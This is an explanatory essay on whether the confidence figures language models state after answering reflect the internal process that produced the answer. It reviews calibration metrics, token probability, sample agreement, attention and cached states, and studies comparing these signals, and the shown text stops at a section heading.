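# Confidence that language models state after answering, and the process that produced the answer

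## What a model is asked for when it is asked how sure it is

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants answer a question by continuing a text that contains it, and will also give a confidence figure for the answer if asked. For example, a person asks for the word for a hare's nest, and the model correctly replies "a form". The person then types "How confident are you?" and the model writes "90%". Stated confidence here means that figure, or an equivalent phrase such as "almost certain". Most research papers call it verbal or verbalized confidence.

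A person who says they are 90% sure can usually also say how they reached the answer, such as whether it came at once or after they hesitated between two candidates. It is much less clear whether a model's stated confidence is connected to the process that produced its answer. The figure might reflect that process, or it might be a new assessment of the answer already in the text, or a number the model writes because people write similar numbers in similar contexts.

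The wording of the request does little to settle what the model is being asked to report. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) used a prompt that asks for the model's best guess and, in the same reply, a number between 0 and 1 for the chance that the guess is right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) showed the model a question with its own earlier answer and had it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%), with no reasoning allowed. Read literally, both prompts ask about the world, for example whether "form" is the word for a hare's nest. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) observed that whether an answer is right remains an external fact even when the model itself proposed it. A model could therefore answer either prompt properly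 without reporting anything about itself.

### How the answer and the figure get written

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. Under sampling, it draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. When the model answers "90%" to a request for its confidence, the software has picked "90" in the same way as any other token and has not read it from a separate measure of confidence inside the model.

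The model computes the probabilities from the text through a series of layers. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B has 28; both models come up often in this research. At each position in the text, the model holds a long vector of numbers, which each layer updates using only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. These vectors are the model's internal states, also called activations. They are unlabeled, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what any of them represents.

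Many recent models also write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. When Kumaran and colleagues put the hare question to Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, its trace described a shallow depression in the ground lined with grass and fur before it reached the word "form". The trace stays in the text and can influence everything the model writes afterwards, including the confidence figure.

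### Three senses of "uncertain while answering"

Testing whether the confidence a model states reflects its uncertainty while answering requires defining that uncertainty. Researchers use at least three measures of it, which can give different results for the same answer.

Token probability is the most direct. The model assigned some probability to each token of its answer, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer:

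p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Multiplying token probabilities makes long answers look doubtful. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59 and ten give 0.35, even though every token was equally probable. Researchers, including Kim and Kang, therefore often take the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases. This is a sensible fix, but Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar noted in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) that it had little theoretical justification.

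Wording is a bigger problem than length, because a model's probability for one answer is split among the different ways of phrasing it. Kuhn and colleagues imagine a model that, when asked for the capital of France, gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. This model is unsure which city is the capital. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris" and the probabilities stay the same, "Paris" still has 0.5, but the two answers that mean Paris now total 0.9, and the remaining doubt is mostly about phrasing. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is 0.94 in both cases when calculated over wordings, but falls to 0.33 in the second when calculated over meanings. Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They avoided it by showing the model lettered options, so that each possible answer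 was a single token.

Sample agreement directly measures how sure a model is of an answer's meaning. The researcher runs the question many times with sampling on and counts how often the model gives the same answer. In the second Paris case, about nine runs in ten would agree, although the token probability of the wording "Paris" is only 0.5. This method needs a way to decide when two wordings count as the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues used a small separate model, which groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. On 300 hand-checked outputs from each of two question sets, its decisions were correct 92.7% of the time for one set and 95.5% for the other. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point to a theory of human confidence based on a similar idea, in which a feeling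 of certainty comes from how much the candidate answers that occur to a person agree.

Agreement is a property of several runs, though, and the model that wrote "a form" ran only once. If the confidence it then states tracks agreement, something in that one run must have served as a proxy for agreement.

The third sense is an internal state that predicts correctness. Researchers record the internal state at a chosen position for thousands of answers, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on answers it was not fitted to, the state carries information about correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), a follow-up to the entropy measure above, instead trained probes to predict from the internal state of a single run how much meanings would vary across samples. A successful probe does not establish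 that the model uses the information the probe found. Kumaran and colleagues could decode correctness at positions where altering the internal state left the stated confidence unchanged.

### Scoring a set of confidence figures

Whatever the figure comes from, one can check it against an answer key. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that of the answers it rates at 80%, about 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. Sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving each group weight according to its size:

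ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings give 0.5 on average, and ratings that place every correct answer above every wrong one give 1.

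If a model rates ten answers at 90% each and seven are correct, the answers form one group with a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7. The model is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.20. AUROC compares each of the seven correct answers with each of the three wrong ones. All 21 pairs are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the ratings don't help identify the wrong answers.

Now suppose that the model rates all ten answers at 70%. The ECE drops to zero, a perfect score, and the AUROC stays at 0.5. The ratings match the model's overall accuracy on such questions but don't separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. If the model instead gives the seven correct answers 60% and the three wrong ones 50%, the AUROC is a perfect 1. The ECE, with the two ratings in separate groups, is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43, the worst of these cases.

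Real models show the same split in milder form. With the ten-phrase prompt, Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, and 0.06 and 0.65 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen was better calibrated, but its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. AUROC is more useful for studying where the stated confidence comes from, since a model can get a low ECE by stating its average accuracy every time. Comparing ECE across papers also requires some care, because Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

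### Where the figure might come from

On the most deflationary account, stated confidence is a learned habit of speech. The training text is full of people saying how sure they are, and later training adds examples of assistants doing the same. On this view, the model has learned what such statements look like and which figures usually follow which kinds of question, and the confidence it states need not depend on anything about the present answer. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on self-monitoring in language models, describes a general version of this view, in which apparent self-assessment is a by-product of copying complex behaviour from the training data.

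*Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models given a scale from 0 to 100 mostly choose from a handful of round numbers, and that their answers still cluster near the top when the scale runs from 60 to 100. This is some evidence that models aren't measuring something and converting it to the scale, which should produce more varied answers. But people round too, and a choice between 80 and 95 can be informative even if the model never answers 83.

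Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of stated confidence in the training data. They worked mainly with the OLMo models, whose training text is public. For each test question, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and the stated figure. They estimated each example's influence on the confidence statement by comparing how training on the example and training on the statement would change the model. The more similar the two changes, the greater the estimated influence. They then compared every example on the topic with every example about confidence. For OLMo2-7B, the topical example was more often the more influential of the two, by a ratio of 1.42 to 1. For the larger OLMo2-13B, the ratio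 was 0.78 to 1 in the same direction of comparison, meaning the confidence example was more often the more influential. Xia and colleagues suggest that this model may therefore be imitating expressions of certainty.

That is suggestive, but I would not lean on it hard.

The ratios hardly change (1.41 and 0.75) when Xia and colleagues leave the stated confidence out of the calculation, which they take as a sign of robustness. It also means the method reveals little about why a model wrote 90 on one occasion and 60 on another. Even if stated confidence derives from training examples on the same topic, it might not depend on how the model reached the answer.

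In both of the other accounts, the model evaluates the answer, but at different times. Under just-in-time computation, as Kumaran and colleagues define it, the model does no dedicated work on confidence while answering. It forms a judgement from what it can gather from the question and the answer only when asked for one. That judgement can still be good, just as a teacher can mark an essay well without having written it. Steyvers and Peters lean towards a similar view, doubting that language models evaluate their answers separately unless a prompt calls for it.

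Under cached retrieval, the model evaluates its answer whether or not anyone will ask how sure it is. A confidence signal forms by the end of the answer and stays in the internal states there, typically at the post-answer position (the first piece of text after the answer, often just a line break). The model retrieves that signal when asked for its confidence. The accounts make different predictions because internal states draw only on earlier text. The model has no access to the coming request at the line break, so a confidence signal that is already there and shapes the later figure counts against a purely just-in-time account. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments favoured cached retrieval as the main route, though perhaps not the only one.

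The accounts can overlap. Even a model with an excellent internal signal has to learn to report a strong signal as "90", and that part is habit on any account. Even if the signal exists before anyone asks how sure the model is, it doesn't have to be a record of how the model produced its answer. The model could finish writing "a form", assess how well those words fit the question, and store the result.

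### Confidence from the same signal, or from a second look

Decision neuroscience has a distinction that applies to this last point. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who sees something move and has to say whether it moved left or right. The true direction d is −1 for left and +1 for right. The person's brain receives a noisy signal, X = d + noise, and the person answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise.

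In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same X that determined the choice. If the two directions are equally common and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the probability that "right" is correct is 1 / (1 + e^(−2X/σ²)). With σ = 1 and a weak signal of X = 0.05, the person answers "right" with 52.5% confidence. A stronger signal raises that number. Confidence never falls below 50%, because any X that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left", so the person can feel unsure but can never judge the answer just given to be probably wrong.

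A second-order system has two related but not identical signals, one behind the choice and one behind the confidence. If the first leads to the answer "right" but the second points left, confidence can fall well below 50%. The person catches more errors when the two signals overlap less and the second is less noisy, and can't catch errors this way if the signals are identical. Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate case, in which the original signal keeps accumulating evidence after the choice. This also allows errors to be caught, and they class it as a special case of the second-order model.

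Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, apply the distinction between first-order and second-order confidence to language models, with token probability as the first-order signal. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the token that the model rates highest, so a readout of the same probabilities will favour the chosen answer and give no reason to call it a mistake. They compare the second-order alternative to the difference between recall and recognition. People sometimes fail to retrieve a name but still know, when they hear the one they came up with, that it is wrong.

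The translation is slightly inexact. An open question has many possible answers, so the top one may have a probability of only 0.2, and a very low first-order figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model has detected an error. In a first-order system, though, no other answer should have a higher probability than the chosen one. This doesn't hold under sampling, because the software may draw "London" at 0.1 when the token probabilities alone show that another answer was more likely. The argument works best for greedy decoding and short answers, which is the setting that Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues used. When they showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct, it confirmed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. It therefore rejected about a third of its errors, which a purely first-order system should have had no basis for doing.

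However, a second-order confidence figure doesn't have to draw on the process that produced the answer. Fleming and Daw stress that the computation is equivalent to judging someone else's performance. A model that reads its own answer as it would a stranger's could catch many errors.

### Predicting correctness and coming from the process

The 90% therefore raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether it predicts if the answer is correct, and the other is whether it comes from the process that produced the answer.

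A stated confidence can help separate right answers from wrong ones without reflecting anything about how the model produced them. A model that states 95% for every question about capital cities and 40% for every question about minor medieval bishops would probably earn a respectable AUROC on a mixed quiz, even if it used no information about its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues raised a similar worry about classifiers they had trained to predict whether a model knows the answer to a question. The classifiers might only have learned how hard the question is in general.

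A model's stated confidence can also match its answering process without matching its accuracy. Suppose that a model has learned a popular misconception, gives the same wrong answer in 19 runs out of 20 with high token probability, and states 95% confidence. The figure reflects the answering process, but the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues use the term faithful calibration for the match between expressed and internal uncertainty, and distinguish it from the usual match between confidence and accuracy. They note that the two can diverge when internal uncertainty is a poor guide to accuracy. Measuring faithfulness also requires choosing which internal quantity the words should match, and the Paris example shows that this choice can change whether a model is judged faithful.

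ECE and AUROC measure only how well a model's stated confidence tracks whether its answers are correct, because they are computed from just the confidence figures and an answer key. Finding out whether the confidence draws on the process that produced the answer takes other evidence, such as the effects of changing the model's internal states directly, or a comparison with an outside judge who sees the same question and answer. Whether it does also depends on how much of that process is still available to the model when it is asked how confident it is.

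## What remains of the answering process when the question about confidence arrives

When a user asks a language model how sure it is of an answer it gave earlier in the same conversation, the model can still use many of the internal states it computed while producing that answer. This contradicts the common claim that a model only sees its own text. The model can't use all of those states, however, and the ones it can use would be exactly the same if someone else had typed the answer.

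### How later positions use earlier states

Every layer of the model includes a step called attention, which brings information from earlier positions to the present one. At each position, the layer turns the internal state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the present position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the state at the present position, t:

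update at t = Σ weight(t, s) × value(s)

weight(t, s) = e^(query(t) · key(s) / √d) ÷ Σ e^(query(t) · key(r) / √d)

Both sums run over all positions up to and including t, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Each layer performs this operation many times in parallel with different queries, keys and values. One might retrieve information from the subject of the question while another retrieves it from the last word of the answer.

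The keys and values at a position depend only on the text up to that point, so they don't change as the text grows. The software keeps them in memory to avoid recomputing them for every new token. When the model starts generating its confidence figure, the stored keys and values include those from the position just before the answer, where it computed what to write. They can hold information that isn't in the text, such as how close a second candidate came to being chosen.

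However, attention lets each layer use only what earlier positions computed in the layers before it. In the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B, layer 30 can draw on what earlier positions computed in layers 1 to 29. Later positions can use what an earlier position computed in layer 60 only in layers 61 and 62, where little further processing is possible. Results from the last layers can reach the first ones only through the text, because the token that the software picks becomes the input at the next position. If a model writes "it's either Canberra or Sydney" before answering, every layer at later positions can use that expression of uncertainty.

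### What is left after "Sydney"

Suppose a person asks a model for the capital of Australia in a prompt that ends with "Answer:", and each city name is a single token. For the next token, the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.55 and "Sydney" 0.40, with the remaining 0.05 spread over other tokens. The software samples from these probabilities and happens to draw "Sydney". The person then asks how confident the model is.

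| Part of the answering process | Can the model use it when stating its confidence? |
|---|---|
| The question and the word "Sydney" | Yes, through the states at those positions |
| The internal states at the colon, where "Canberra" was ahead | Yes, except for the output of the last layer |
| The finished probabilities, 0.55 and 0.40 | No, but it might estimate them from the states at the colon |
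| The random draw that produced "Sydney" | No |
| The answers that other runs would have given | No |

Later positions cannot access the finished probabilities, because the model calculates them from the output of the last layer, which attention does not read. They can access the states from earlier layers, which may already lean towards "Canberra". A model could therefore, in principle, detect a mismatch between those states and the word "Sydney" in the text, and state low confidence.

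Only the chosen token remains after the draw. The draw depends on a random number and on a setting called temperature, which can make the probabilities more even or less even beforehand. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the chance of drawing "Canberra" from 0.55 to about 0.65. The model's internal states are the same at either setting.

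With a one-token answer and a temperature of 1, about 55 runs in 100 would give "Canberra", so the states at the colon contain what the model would need to estimate sample agreement across runs. This is not true for longer answers. Two runs on a hard mathematics problem follow different paths from the first token at which they differ, and the model computes states only for the path that the software takes. A hundred runs might end in five different answers without anything in a single run reflecting that count. The model could still have learned that its answers to problems of this kind tend to vary, but that would be knowledge about the type of problem.

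### Answers the model wrote and answers it was given

None of this depends on the model having written the answer itself. In the first layer, the state at a position depends on the token there and, through attention, on the tokens before it. The second layer works on the results of the first, the third on the results of the second, and so on. Every internal state is therefore a function of the text up to its position:

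state(layer, position t) = f(layer; token 1, token 2, …, token t)

The function that computes a model's internal states from tokens has no input that marks a token as the model's own. Texts that are identical token for token produce the same states, apart from small rounding differences.

Kumaran and colleagues showed the model its own earlier answers. They point out that the state at the post-answer position is then the same as it was when the model generated the answer, and they relied on this.

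Because of this equivalence, an early confidence signal in such experiments is not, by itself, a record of how the model arrived at its answer. A model that received the same text from elsewhere would compute the same signal in the same place. This qualifies Kumaran and colleagues' description of confidence as something the model computes automatically during answer generation.

Three conversations about the capital of Australia can have identical text even though the answer "Sydney" came from a different source in each. In the first, the software randomly selected "Sydney" although the model gave "Canberra" a higher probability. In the second, a researcher typed "Sydney" in place of the model's answer. In the third, a different model supplied it. If the original model is then asked how confident it is, it assigns the same probability to each possible confidence figure in all three conversations,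 because the text is the same.

The figure could still depend on the answering process. In all three conversations, the original model computes the states at the colon, where "Canberra" is ahead. Even when the answer is supplied, the model does everything it would have done up to the moment of the draw. The next token is then "Sydney", whoever chose it.

The stated confidence could therefore come from the states at the colon, which determine how the model would answer, or from an assessment of "Sydney" that the model makes once the word is in the text. Knowing who wrote the answer doesn't help distinguish these possibilities, so researchers have to change the states at one position and see whether the stated confidence changes. Kumaran and colleagues found that it changed when they intervened just after the answer but not just before it.

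If a model can judge its own answers better than outsiders can, that advantage has to come from its parameters, the numbers fixed in training that determine the function f. A second model given the same conversation computes its own states at the colon and might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.99. The original model would keep its advantage even if a person had typed the same answer.

### When the preceding text differs

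People rarely supply an answer in exactly the form the model would have produced. Someone might write, "A friend of mine thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney. How likely is that?" The answer is then part of the user's message, which chat software marks as the user's, and no position in the text corresponds to the colon where the model was about to answer. The model may well have the information that Canberra is the capital, but it has to use that information while reading someone else's claim.

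If two texts differ, the model's states are the same up to the first difference, and every state from that point on can change. So if a researcher keeps the question and replaces "Sydney" with "Canberra", the states at the colon before the answer stay the same, and any change in the stated confidence must come from the answer or what follows it. The architecture determines only which states can change, so researchers have to measure how much the swap changes the confidence.

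The timing of the confidence request matters for the same reason. Kim and Kang ask for confidence before the model answers, so the model can prepare its figure while it answers. Kumaran and colleagues ask afterwards. A confidence signal at the end of the answer would therefore be stronger evidence with their prompt than with Kim and Kang's that the model evaluates its answers without being asked.

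### The same reply, the next turn and a new session

When the model states its confidence in the same reply as its answer, everything in the "yes" rows of the table is available, along with the reasoning trace if there is one.

OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers who use the company's models, describes each request as "independent and stateless". The model has access to earlier turns because the software supplies the conversation history again. By the next turn, the states from the previous one may be gone from memory. This makes no difference to the confidence figure, because the states are a function of the text and the model computes the same ones again if the software supplies all of it, including the trace.

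If the software leaves out the reasoning trace, the model loses both the text of the trace and the internal states it computed with that text in context. For example, a model multiplying 47 by 83 might work out in its trace that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 3 is 141, then add the two. By the time it writes "3,901", that answer probably has a token probability close to 1. In the next turn, "3,901" comes straight after the question, and the model computes new states for it that don't draw on 3,760 or 141. The model can still judge that the number is about the right size and ends in the right digit, and a reasoning model might redo the multiplication before it states its confidence. Its stated confidence would then have a good basis, but that basis would be the new calculation, not the one that produced the answer.

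A new session usually starts with even less. If someone pastes in a question and an answer, the model receives only those words, without the rest of the original conversation. An exact copy of the conversation, including the reasoning trace, would restore the original internal states if the same model processed it, but users normally can't make one. OpenAI, for instance, lets developers pass reasoning from one turn to the next but doesn't show them the text of that reasoning.

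A different model computes different internal states even from an exact copy of the conversation. Developers can switch models between turns, so this can happen within a single conversation. As of November 2026, OpenAI let the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) reuse each other's reasoning, but left the reasoning out when a developer switched to a different family, such as GPT-5.5. If Sol answers a question and Luna states the confidence, Luna may receive Sol's reasoning but processes it with its own parameters.

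### Which models keep their reasoning between turns

Whether a model still has its reasoning trace in the next turn depends on the product, and the defaults changed during 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* described conversations in which the questions and answers carried over from turn to turn but the reasoning did not. By early September, OpenAI's *Model guidance* said that GPT-5.6 reuses the available reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older models use only the reasoning from the current turn. In November these defaults were unchanged, and GPT-6.1 Sol also supported reusing reasoning from all turns. A model can reuse earlier reasoning only if the developer's request gives access to the earlier responses.

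Anthropic similarly keeps earlier reasoning for some Claude models and removes it for others. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, as it stood in October 2026, the software keeps the reasoning by default for Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. It removes the reasoning by default for older Opus and Sonnet models and for Haiku 4.5 and earlier Haiku models. Developers can override either default.

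A reasoning trace can also be lost partway through a conversation. For some accounts, Anthropic returns an error if a developer has changed the text before a stretch of reasoning. The developer can continue by removing the affected reasoning, and the model then proceeds without it.

Google's Gemini models return "thought signatures", which Google's *Thought Signatures* defines as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process. According to Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, developers using Gemini 3 have to send these signatures back with later requests to keep the full context over several turns. Google's Korean guide *Gemini가 생각 중* (roughly, "Gemini is thinking"), whose sample code specifies an interface version of 20 May 2026, describes an alternative in which Google's servers store the conversation and handle the signatures automatically. Whether Gemini's reasoning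 carries over to later turns therefore depends partly on how a developer has set up the application.

These defaults apply to developers, and a person using a chat app generally can't see which settings it uses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex keep the model's private reasoning in the conversation history. When a conversation gets too long, the software replaces it with a summary. Anthropic offers developers a similar feature. After such a summary, even the answer may remain only as a paraphrase, and the model computes its states from the new wording.

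The same post gives some idea of how much a model can lose when its trace is discarded. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had a record of its moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The software also cut off the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of cutting off old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI made both changes together and had an interest in a higher score, and the games didn't involve stating confidence. But the result makes it plausible that a trace contains information a model can't easily recover from its visible output.

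### Whether training gives a model reason to use these states

Even if a model has access to its earlier states, it may not use them to state its confidence. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text that people have written. If a forum post reads "The capital is Sydney, I'm 90% sure", the 90 depends on how sure the poster felt. To predict it, the model needs to learn what such posters tend to know and which figures they tend to use. Its own uncertainty between Canberra and Sydney is at best an indirect clue, useful to the extent that questions which are hard for the model are also hard for people. The training text also supplies every token, so in this phase the model never practises continuing from answers sampled from its own probabilities.

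Later training doesn't clearly teach a model to base its confidence statements on its internal states either. Developers reward replies that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a test of computer code. A model can do well on both even if its confidence statements are unrelated to its internal states.

This is a good argument against assuming that models report their own uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the states are useless to them. When a model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the parameters behind that prediction, including those that produce the keys and values at earlier positions. Training therefore favours computing something at the end of an answer if it helps to predict later text. An assessment of the answer's quality could plausibly help in this way. Quiz transcripts and forum threads often contain answers followed by "correct" or "no, it's Canberra",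 and a model that has already assessed "Sydney" by the end of the line can better predict which comes next.

Kumaran and colleagues point to a similar pattern in how models recall facts. Earlier research found that a model gathers many attributes of a subject at the last token of the subject's name and later retrieves the one it needs. So it wouldn't be strange for a model to store an assessment of its answer before anyone asks for it.

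The forum example supports only part of the case for self-report. To predict how people react to "Sydney", a model needs to assess the answer, whoever gave it, but doesn't need to track how close it came to writing "Canberra" itself. If predicting text teaches a model to store anything after an answer, it is most likely a judgement of how well the answer fits the question. Training on the model's own answers could change this if it rewarded accurate confidence, because how close a model came to giving a different answer is better evidence about its own mistakes than about someone else's.

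The training objective can make some of these possibilities more likely than others, but only testing can show what a particular model does. A simple first step is to compare the model's stated confidence with its token probabilities and with how often it repeats the answer.

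## Stated confidence compared with token probabilities, repeated samples and swapped answers

If a model's stated confidence comes from the process that produced its answer, it should track other signals from that process, such as the answer's token probability and how often the model gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. Researchers first made this comparison to learn which signal better predicts whether an answer is right. Their results conflicted, partly because they defined "the model's own probability" differently in each study.

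### Conflicting results, 2022 to 2024

Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer, showed it the question and the answer again, and asked whether the answer was true. They measured the probability that the model gave to the word "True", which they called P(True). This measure combines features of token probability and stated confidence. It varies continuously, as other token probabilities do, instead of coming in round numbers, but the token is a verdict on the answer rather than part of it. A model can give an answer a low probability while writing it and a high P(True) afterwards. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones better in larger models, up to the largest, which had 52 billion parameters. It improved further when the prompt also listed other answers that the model had sampled for the same question.

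*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence models stated was better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that agreement among repeated samples did better than stated confidence.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found that token probability was a better indicator of whether an answer was correct than stated confidence. They asked four models to follow each short answer with the word "certain" or "uncertain". They also used token probability to label each answer as certain or uncertain, with a cut-off chosen using a fifth of the questions. They then counted how often each label matched whether the answer was correct. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the label from token probability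 matched 67% of the time and the stated word 53%. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 73% and 45%.

This comparison favors token probability, which had a tuned cut-off, while the stated words had no tuning. Llama 2 answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so a rule that called every answer uncertain would have been right 70% of the time, and the tuned cut-off added about two points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same rule would have been right 58% of the time, so the cut-off added about ten points, which is a more convincing gain.

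Kim and Kang reviewed what twelve published comparisons had measured. Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities, so they estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples. Xiong and colleagues measured agreement among samples drawn with a prompt that also asked for confidence. Ni and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, also under a prompt that asked for confidence, while several other teams used a prompt that didn't. The comparisons also used different models and question sets, so there was little reason to expect one method to do best in all of them.

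### The same answer after four different prompts

To find out how much such choices matter, Kim and Kang varied only the way they measured token probability. They used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, covering trivia, school science, popular misconceptions and academic subjects. This gave 20 pairs of model and question set, with 734 to 1,155 questions in each. Each model wrote an answer and a confidence figure in one reply, under greedy decoding. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the figure and the mark for correctness fixed, placed different texts before the answer, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities after each text.

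| Text before the answer | Mean token probability | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question; the reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess; the reply starts with "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The full prompt that produced the answer; the reply starts with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

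Stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.702 in every row because the stated figures are the same throughout. When token probability is measured after a bare question, it is only slightly better than guessing, and stated confidence is clearly the better signal. When it is measured under the prompt that produced the answer, token probability is better. Kim and Kang counted a reversal in a pair only if the statistical uncertainty was small enough to support it. The better signal changed between the first and last rows in 8 of the 20 pairs by AUROC, and also in 8 by ECE. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the longer prompt must have changed their ranking and not just raised all the probabilities.

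Token probability had almost the same mean ECE after the bare question (0.309) and under the full prompt (0.308), but the error reversed direction in most pairs. Mean token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairs after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 under the full prompt.

Asking for a probability contributed little to the improvement in ranking. When Kim and Kang deleted that request from the full prompt, AUROC changed by only 0.002. AUROC rose most when they added the instruction to give only a short guess. This may be because a chat model given only the question would normally begin a sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is", which makes "Canberra" an improbable first word even if the model has high confidence in that answer. Kim and Kang don't assign each part of the prompt a fixed share of the effect, since the size of each change depends on the order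 of the edits.

The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was smaller and less consistent in base models, which have not had chat training. It was also small for four of the five chat models when they chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer. In that format, models are told to give only a letter, even in the shorter prompt.

No row of the table is clearly the model's real confidence. The bare question seems the cleanest prompt, but the model didn't produce the answer there. The prompt that did produce the answer gives it an advantage, because greedy decoding chose those tokens for their high probability in that context. Kim and Kang measured this effect by collecting a second set of answers under the short-guess instruction. The two answers differed for about 60% of the questions. In those cases, the original answer's token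 probability was 0.32 higher than the second answer's under the original prompt and 0.12 lower under the short-guess instruction.

The probability of an answer always depends on the text before it, so there is no neutral "original probability" to compare with a stated figure. A claim that a model is more or less confident than its own probabilities therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the prompt. A researcher who wants to know where the stated figure comes from still has good reason to prefer the prompt that produced the answer, because the answering process ran only on that prompt.

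### Tracking confidence from question to question

AUROC and ECE compare each signal with an answer key. A more direct test is whether the signals rise and fall together. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed options, each model gave an answer and, in the same reply, a confidence score from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues compared the score with the probability of the chosen option. The question-level linear correlation averaged 0.135, which means one signal accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. The choice of prompt probably explains little of this weak correlation, because Kim and Kang found only a small shift for most models with lettered options.

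The relationship looks much stronger in averages. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each signal for every combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between the averages rose to 0.48. Much of that correlation arises because chat-trained models have higher averages on both signals than base models. Among the chat models alone, the correlation between the averages was −0.005.

Ni and colleagues had found a similar contrast with four older models. For individual questions from a set of Google searches, the rank correlation between token probability and the words "certain" and "uncertain" was 0.22 to 0.37. When they sorted the questions by token probability into ten groups and averaged within each, the correlation was 0.75 to 0.95. The correlations for individual questions were low partly because the scale had only two words. GPT-3.5 Turbo called 21% of its answers uncertain, and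 with that split even a perfect ordering would give a correlation of only about 0.7, which is still far above its actual 0.22.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that many different internal values produce the same score. Smaller base models, for example, often gave almost every answer an 8 or a 10. Stated scores that were more spread out tended to correlate better with the option probabilities but also to differ more from them in value. In chat-trained models, the option probabilities cluster near 1, so a weak correlation with stated confidence is partly due to how little those probabilities vary.

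Changing the prompt did not improve the match between stated scores and option probabilities. Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks placed before the question all raised the scores and weakened their correlation with the probabilities. Telling the model that its score should reflect its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. That isn't surprising, because later positions cannot attend to the last layer's output.

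### The faithfulness score cMFG

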